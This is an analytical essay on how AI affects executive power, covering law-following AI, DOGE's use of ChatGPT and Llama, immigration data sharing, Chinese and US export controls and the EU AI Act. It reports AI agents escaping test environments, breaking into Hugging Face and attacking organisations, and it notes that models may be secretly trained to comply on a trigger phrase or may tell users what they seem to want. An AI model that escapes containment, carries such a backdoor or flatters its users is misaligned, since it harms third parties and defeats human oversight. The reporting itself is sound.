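Most of the essay is a list of research questions. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask, for example, whether people should be able to sue for damages when government AI violates their rights, and whether engineers could design agents that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress. They also ask which delays caused by human officials are worth keeping. That question may be the hardest, because delays that protect some people from unlawful orders also keep others waiting for disability payments.

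*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that AI could also make the executive easier to oversee. The government took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle air pollution, during which it received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. A judge or a congressional aide could use AI to find and test the assumptions in a record of that size. Caputo would require agencies to document every AI system they use in a decision, and to go through a new public process whenever an update effectively changes the rule the system applies, for example by moving the threshold for asylum.

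AI could also give people who deal with the government faster answers, and make it more likely that two people with the same facts get the same answer. At present an asylum seeker's chances depend heavily on which immigration judge hears the case. A system that logs its work could leave better evidence of bias than an official who doesn't disclose his reasons. But outsiders need access to the logs to check for bias, and the White House has already withheld every page of its voluntary framework for frontier models.

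### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. A shorter essay by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan focuses on government AI agents with coercive powers, such as surveillance and prosecution. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users without any legal limit. If a president ordered Navy commandos to kill a political rival, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so its designers would have to build in the refusal.

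The proposal for law-following AI would give AI agents some of the legal duties that persons have, but not a person's rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, compares this arrangement with Spain's legal category of entities without legal personality.

Companies already train models to refuse some requests. It is harder to show that a model will refuse when nobody is testing it, or that nobody has secretly trained it to comply when given a particular phrase. Somebody also has to decide what the law requires when it is unclear. In the executive branch that is usually the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers answer to the president. In 2002 the office approved the waterboarding of a prisoner, so a model that followed the office's opinions would have accepted an order to do it. If a model followed its developer's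 view of the law instead, the government could fairly object, as Hegseth did about Anthropic, that a private company was deciding what officials may do.

The administration has been trying to stop developers from vetoing government uses of their AI. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It instructs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Officials might treat a company's built-in safeguard against unlawful surveillance as a way of preventing use.

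The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and using AI to censor free speech, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But it gives nobody a right to enforce these limits in court, so the executive would police itself. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the assurances "lip service". That is a little harsh, since a written ban gives a reluctant officer something to cite, though an AI agent trained only to obey would not be reluctant. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that Congress should put the limit on surveillance into law.

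Rozenshtein suggests other limits, including congressional approval before agencies deploy powerful AI systems, emergency declarations that expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and an independent inspector general for AI. He concedes that a president could veto bills that restrict his own power. A president might also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did with about 17 inspectors general within a week of returning to office in 2025.

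Congress would have more leverage through its control of spending. A president can veto a separate bill about AI fairly easily, but he needs Congress to pass the bills that keep the government running. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first prove, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The condition would have to cover staff time and computers as well as purchases, because an agency can download an open-weight model for free. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the Supreme Court might see the condition as interfering with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

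The test would mean little if officials who answer to the president ran it. Congress could give the job to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an officer whom it alone can remove. The office could test an AI system and publish the results, but it probably could not forbid an agency to use the system. Congress might have to wait for the next spending bill to block that use, and by then the agency could have been using the system for months.

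## What governments have done with AI in administration and enforcement

Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget combines the lists. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447, up from 271 in 2024. NASA reported 425, Veterans Affairs 367, Energy 340 and Justice 314.

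Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates that the number of AI uses reported by federal agencies rose 69% in one year and fivefold in two years. GovExec puts the annual increase at 105% because it starts from a smaller 2024 total of 1,757. Even the lower figure overstates how much more agencies are using AI. NASA listed only 18 uses in 2024, and its spokeswoman attributed the next year's jump to new reporting requirements, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 50%. Many of the listed uses are also still only planned. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

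The inventory has 170 law enforcement entries from the Justice Department and 86 from Homeland Security. But it leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, other agencies' national security work, and whatever the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) did with AI. Evidence of how AI affects presidential power therefore comes mostly from lawsuits, audits and leaks.

Federal agencies must take extra precautions, such as testing and offering a way to appeal, when a use of AI is "high-impact", meaning that AI is the "principal basis" for an important decision. The Biden administration's rule also covered AI that "significantly influenced" such a decision. Agencies put 445 uses in the new category, nearly half of them at Veterans Affairs, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk. Between the two inventories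 of AI uses, 32 uses lost their stricter label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. The usual explanation was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That test is easy to evade, because an official who accepts every recommendation can still claim to have made the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category.

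A few entries concern the president's policies. Two tools at Health and Human Services search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, suggested using AI to keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". The two tools are a modest version of the presidential model Rozenshtein imagined, since they compare documents with written orders and don't predict what the president would want.

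### The emails to federal employees

New leaders arrived at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on 20 January 2025, and four days later they could email the whole federal workforce. They had skipped the boards that normally review new systems, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025). Scripts on one specialist's computer sent the messages and analysed the replies.

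On 28 January the office offered employees a deferred resignation, which they could accept by replying "resign". DOGE staff used Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to sort the replies and count the acceptances, according to documents seen by WIRED and quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. The model apparently ran on the government's own computers, so Meta would have had no say in how it was used. This was clerical work, and it isn't evidence that anyone used Llama to look for disloyalty.

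From 22 February the office also asked every employee for a weekly list of five accomplishments, and Elon Musk, who led DOGE, threatened dismissal for anyone who didn't answer. Employees feared that an AI would read the lists, but ITC.ua reports no evidence that Llama did. The inspector general's documented complaint is that OPM had no procedure for handling sensitive or classified information in the replies, some of which may have ended up on the specialist's laptop. OPM answered that it had told employees not to send classified material, and that emailing all staff would be routine at almost any other organisation.

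OPM's first privacy assessment called replies "explicitly voluntary". After employees pointed out in a lawsuit that they had been ordered to reply, OPM issued a new version without that claim, FedScoop reported. OPM ended the weekly emails in August 2025, a day after the inspector general sent it a draft of the audit, though OPM said its director had already decided to end them.

A more serious but unproven allegation is that DOGE was using AI to search communications at the Environmental Protection Agency for hostility to Trump. Fortune (2025) relayed the claim from a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. The agency told Reuters that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but this did not directly address whether DOGE was using AI to search communications.

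### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million that Congress had already appropriated. The judge in the resulting lawsuits reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony (McMahon 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

Trump had ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed, and staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated how closely each recent grant was connected to DEI. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked on grants or in the humanities. For grants that the staff had found unconnected to DEI, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of fewer than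 120 characters and never defined DEI.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, saying this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the reasons came from ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects where the stated reason made no sense, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name.

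McMahon suspended the terminations in July 2025. The government had at first given her 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and it produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to complete the record. In May 2026 she ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her as writing that the use of AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor permits it.

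ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for few grants. DOGE marked about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal". He and Cavanaugh mostly used the model to produce reasons in bulk for cuts they already wanted to make. McMahon suspected that it had been giving them the answers they seemed to want. A human expert asked for 1,000 such reasons might have objected, or at least asked for a definition of DEI.

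Fox's use of AI also left unusually good evidence, because he saved the answers in a spreadsheet. Future plaintiffs may not have such evidence. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that they need not keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (reported by Will, 2026, in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). A review like Fox's shouldn't count as personal convenience, but the person who used the AI will often be the first to decide whether it does.

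DOGE also used AI to find contracts to cancel at Veterans Affairs, after Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. ProPublica obtained the code and found that it relied on older general-purpose models, which sometimes invented a contract's value. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the code, admitted mistakes but said that a person reviewed every contract before it was canceled. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who did these reviews.

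### Immigration enforcement

In spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against the FBI's crime database. An official told a federal judge that 10 to 20 employees did the work in two or three weeks. They found about 6,400 matches, and the government terminated the records showing that thousands of students were in the country legally. Some had only a traffic offence or a dropped charge. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, judges issued dozens of restraining orders, and in late April the government restored the records.

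As far as the court record shows, this was ordinary name-matching. It was still far faster than Truman's loyalty programme, so a president's capacity to screen large groups had grown greatly before anyone added AI. The errors came from acting on a match without reading the file.

It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the revocation of visas over political speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to scan student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". At a trial that July, a senior ICE official described a much more manual process, in which analysts were reassigned to examine more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote roughly 100 to 200 reports on protesters. In September Judge William Young ruled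 that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech, a finding that didn't depend on whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets.

In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system intended to help choose whom to arrest and to track people who leave. No court or auditor has published an account of how often it is wrong. In January 2026 NBC News reported that an AI tool had sorted ICE recruits badly. It was supposed to find applicants with police experience, who needed less training, but it also picked people whose résumés contained the word "officer", such as compliance officers. ICE sent some of them to field offices without the full course and had to bring them back for training.

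### Joining tax, benefit and immigration records

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" by giving officials he designated access to unclassified records across the government. The following month the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would help Immigration and Customs Enforcement find people by confirming their addresses. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned, but the agreement went ahead.

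ICE sent the IRS about 1.28 million names in June, and in August the IRS matched roughly 47,000 of them. Federal law allows such disclosures for some criminal investigations, but only if the requesting agency already has the person's address. Many of ICE's requests contained no usable address. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in November 2025, and in February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times. That same week, an appeals court in another case had refused to block the two agencies' agreement to share data, so the legal problem lay largely in how they carried it out.

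Homeland Security also expanded SAVE, a system for checking the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. It linked SAVE to Social Security records, and states began using it to look for noncitizens among their voters. Texas checked its list of more than 18 million voters, and 2,724 were flagged as possible noncitizens. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people flagged in the county had already shown proof of citizenship. Only a tiny share of all voters were wrongly flagged, but some citizens had to prove their citizenship again or lose the right to vote.

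Courts have been less willing to bar DOGE from the records altogether. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security data while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted to the trial court that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

These systems mostly compare names and numbers, which computers have done for decades. The change came when the president told agencies to stop keeping their records separate. AI could make the combined records much more useful, for example by matching different spellings of a name or summarising everything the government holds on one person, but the public evidence so far is about combining the records, not using AI on them.

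### Writing and cutting regulations

In July 2025, the Washington Post published a DOGE presentation describing an AI tool for finding federal rules that no statute requires. The presentation proposed examining about 200,000 rules and abolishing half of them by January 2026. It said the tool had already reviewed 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write all of its deregulatory proposals. A housing official told the newspaper the tool had misread the law several times. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

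By January 2026, agencies had repealed nowhere near 100,000 rules. To repeal a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that can survive a lawsuit. Writing the first draft faster shortens only one of those steps. This offers some reassurance to anyone worried about presidents using AI to rewrite the law, but an administration that issues enough proposals at once may exhaust the groups that would challenge them.

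The Transportation Department has also tried using AI to draft new rules. Its general counsel told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule and that "good enough" would do, according to meeting notes reported in January 2026. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. AI drafting presumably appealed to the department partly because it had fewer people left to write rules.

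### Political control in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress opposition comes from China, since none of the American cases measures this. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, draws on 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the next quarter.

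It is much harder to show that the purchases worked, because places that expect unrest buy more cameras and also have more unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest and which local officials can't control. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, including for commercial customers.

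The study's design is clever, but its findings remain somewhat uncertain because places that bought a lot of AI may also have tightened control in other ways that the data don't capture. The study also covers an older technology, camera systems that can identify who attended a protest, rather than language models that can read what people write beforehand.

Later work describes this newer use but does not measure its effect on unrest. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance proposals. One was for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could see the requests but not whether anyone built the system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) documents Chinese work on AI for censorship, policing, courts and prisons, including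 models for minority languages that could help officials monitor people whose speech earlier tools handled badly. Much of its evidence comes from official and company documents, which tend to exaggerate how well products work.

### Where AI has measurably helped

The US Treasury says it recovered $1 billion in fiscal year 2024 by using machine learning to find fraudulent cheques faster. That was about a quarter of the roughly $4 billion in fraud and improper payments it reported preventing or recovering that year. These are the Treasury's own figures, but recovered money is easier to verify than time saved.

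The Department of Veterans Affairs cut its backlog of disability claims by more than half in the year or so after January 2025. Software that gathers medical evidence for each claim probably contributed. But the department also relied on a lot of overtime, and it has not published an estimate that separates their effects.

Claims about saved time are even weaker. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants with Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial over the same months and found no robust evidence that time savings made its staff more productive. Staff may well use the time they save for things that nobody measures.

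### Capacity, control and missing staff

The Treasury's fraud detection makes the state more capable without giving the president much more control, because Congress has already made cheque fraud a crime and nobody in the White House needs to tell the software what to look for. In the case of the humanities grants, the president gained control while the endowment lost expertise. Two employees answering to the White House took decisions that Congress had given to someone else. AI helped them act quickly, but they had that power because the acting chairman didn't think he could refuse.

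Much of the tighter control since 2025 came from changes in staff, which left fewer people to object to orders and brought in some who had come to carry them out. OPM counted about 317,000 people leaving the federal government that year. In March 2025, Homeland Security closed or gutted three of its internal oversight offices, including the one for civil rights. *DOGE Isn’t Dead. Here’s What Its Operatives Are Doing Now* (Kelly and Elliott, 2025) quotes government sources who said that DOGE had "burrowed into the agencies like ticks".

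The cuts also weakened the state, and therefore the president's ability to use AI. In the email audit, OPM answered all eight of the inspector general's requests late, partly because it had lost experienced staff, though officials also interrupted the auditors' demonstrations. Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time federal jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Many of the specialists hired under Biden were still on probation when the dismissals began, which made them easy to remove. Outside contractors are already involved in 72% of the deployed AI uses whose origin is known, so a president who dismisses the government's engineers can still buy AI, but he has fewer people who can tell him whether it works.

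## Executives outside the United States

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each government commands its own under different rules. A French president can order a launch alone, while in India the formal power belongs to a political council that the prime minister chairs. Britain depends heavily on the United States, because its submarines carry missiles from a stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. If Washington withdrew that support, the British force would gradually become unusable, but a prime minister could still order a launch in the meantime, and no American official could prevent it.

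Very few governments have that kind of control over a frontier model. Most rent access from an American company that runs the model on its own servers, so they depend on both the company and the US government, which can give the company orders. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) compares this dependence to relying on the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend allies with American nuclear weapons. The comparison fits countries such as Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. But an ally can go decades without the American promise being tested, while a ministry notices as soon as its rented model stops working.

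### What allies could do in June 2026

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June. The EU lost access within days because the Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign users without a licence, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". EU officials also took their case to the White House. Lobbying Anthropic had little point because it wanted its foreign customers back but could not lawfully serve them.

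Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without models with such weak safeguards.

Attal's comparison exaggerates the damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considers comparable to Fable, stayed on sale in Europe, and few European public services depended on American models. The episode is better evidence of how little control allied governments had. A week before the letter, Trump had instructed his national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on. Allied governments had no similar protection against an order from Trump, and they got neither notice nor a hearing.

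The allies then mostly negotiated. At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Amodei met Trump there, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. After the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the American government on extending Mythos to foreign partners. The allies therefore seem to have regained access largely because the American government changed its position. Chatham House warns that a trusted-partner scheme would leave the excluded countries more exposed to cyberattack.

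The EU had already begun a "tech sovereignty" programme at the start of June, but it had also scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud computing and AI. Developing advanced AI is also dauntingly expensive. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet Shamir notes that its models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

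A cheaper option is Shamir's suggestion that Europe build data centres for American AI companies that are short of computing capacity, so that a cut-off would hurt them too. Anthropic is so short that in May it agreed to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. This dependence on Europe might make a president hesitate, but Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic as a company and would have applied equally to servers in Frankfurt. Allies probably have more leverage over chips, since ASML's machines come from the Netherlands, and most advanced memory and AI processors come from South Korea and Taiwan. To use that leverage, allies would have to threaten an industry that earns much of its money from American customers and, in most cases, a government that guarantees their defence.

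A government can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It then possesses the model, as a nuclear state possesses its weapons, though the model is some months behind the best. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that their appeal is awkward for an administration that wants the world to build on American AI.

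### Private companies under the Chinese party-state

Private companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build China's leading models, so if private ownership weakened every executive, it should weaken China's too. China's premier and ministries take direction from the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, so in practice the executive is the party leadership and the agencies under it.

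China's executive can direct companies in ways that an American president can't. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". Earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic images and video. Companies often act before they are ordered to. After China introduced new requirements for AI that imitates people, some large platforms suspended their role-play features for review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

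The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members. These groups' influence on business decisions varies, and outsiders can rarely judge it. Small shareholdings can give the state more formal power. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors.

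China's data laws also give officials power over companies, which need permission to send important data abroad and must assist the intelligence services. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, Chinese regulators opened a data-security review and ordered the country's app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange and accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion.

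A Chinese company that publicly refused the military, as Anthropic did, would not survive the refusal. It could in theory sue an agency, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a judge would be unlikely to suspend a punishment the leadership wanted. The executive could also turn to several other developers. Chinese companies own their model weights much as American ones do, so the state possesses less, but private ownership does little to stop officials from directing the owners.

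Beijing still has reasons to be careful with its AI companies, since it needs the best of them to be willing and able to compete if it wants to catch up with the United States. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's recent AI rules gave the public little protection and served partly to signal support for the industry and coordinate it. Companies and academics help shape the rules, and a comprehensive AI law has been on the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

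### The draft export controls of October 2026

In mid-2026 Chinese officials held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The government's 16 October proposal was much closer to simple registration. The public record doesn't show whether the companies persuaded Beijing or it had its own reasons for restraint.

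The draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Other exports would need a licence, including models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

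The exemptions matter more than the list. In a question-and-answer statement, the commerce ministry said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A company publishing new weights would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it applied, though this presumably excludes the prohibited technologies. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without a licence. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own overseas cloud could also get the automatic licence.

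Lutnick's letter treated a foreigner's use of Fable as an export even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese ministry does not count such use as an export and concentrates on transfers of the technology itself. The Chinese approach is more coherent, because a company that keeps the weights at home can still cut off a foreign user later. But the automatic licence repeats an oddity of the Biden administration's rule on weights. A company might have to wait for permission to serve one foreign customer, yet could publish the same model for everyone almost at once.

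Exporters have had to register such transfers since the day the draft appeared, although the ministry is still finishing the rules. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The system has not visibly slowed anyone so far, but through it officials learn of some releases in advance, and they could later make the procedure stricter.

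### Why Beijing lets the weights out

The commerce ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation and help poorer countries develop their own AI. It promises extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors. There are also more self-interested reasons to publish model weights. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve hundreds of millions of foreigners from their own data centres, but anyone who downloads a model supplies the computing power. Publishing weights also reassures customers who would never send their data to a server in China. After June, a model that no foreign government could switch off presumably became even more attractive.

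The party loses little control at home when a model is published for download. A company that uses the model to build a chatbot for the Chinese public still has to register the chatbot and is responsible for its output. Abroad, Beijing gives up the power that Washington used in June, because it can't withdraw a model from a Canadian hospital that has its own copy.

This bargain makes most sense for a country that is behind. If a Chinese company took the lead, publishing its best model would give up that lead to American laboratories, and Beijing would have much more reason to refuse the licence. Officials also worry about hackers attacking Chinese networks with Chinese models, which may be why malicious code is on the prohibited list. The leadership can reverse the present policy of openness for any model whose weights are still private.

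### The European Commission's statute

The European Commission is the EU's executive. Its 27 members, one from each country, make decisions together. Unlike the White House and the Chinese leadership, it has no army or intelligence service, and the EU's only nuclear weapons belong to France. Its power over AI models comes from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments passed in 2024.

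Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel it.

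The first test of these powers concerns incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

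The case could fail because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risks properly. That argument seems reasonable for a model the company already sells in Europe, and weaker for one it had never released. Lutnick shut down two models in an afternoon without first having to settle such questions, while the Commission has had its powers since August and is still deciding whether to open a case.

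The Commission has a fairly strong form of denial within Europe and partial direction over foreign companies, although it owns no frontier model. But in June it had to ask the White House for access to Mythos, because its power to remove models from the market does not help it obtain one. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, which remain with the member states. France could decide to build autonomous weapons with Mistral's models, and the Commission would have no say under the Act.

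### What is American about the American case

Model weights are as easy to copy in Hangzhou as in San Francisco because they are files, and China's draft reflects this by leaving published work unrestricted. Influence over the supply of chips varies more between governments. The United States can block a Taiwanese factory's sales to China, and no other government has comparable reach.

Companies in the United States, China and Europe all developed AI for commercial customers, so private ownership is common to all three. Its effect on the executive depends on the law. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and keep its other customers because a judge suspended most of the punishment within weeks. The American president's weakness in that dispute therefore came as much from the courts as from Anthropic's ownership of its weights. American law also explains some of his strength. Lutnick could act at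 once, without having to publish his reasons, because Congress had passed a broad export statute and no law on frontier models.

Civilians also use advanced AI every day, but this protects Americans more than people in other countries. A president who withdraws a popular model angers American voters and businesses, who can punish him for it. British hospitals and Japanese banks that depend on the model have no vote in American elections, so their dependence restrains him much less and gives him something to bargain with.

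Any government can use AI for administrative work, and it needs no American law to do so. But a government that rents its models depends on the country that supplies them. A prime minister who replaced thousands of officials with AI agents might get much tighter control over the civil service. If the agents ran on an American model such as Claude, though, a letter from the US government could stop the work of whole departments, and the officials who used to do that work would no longer be there to take over.
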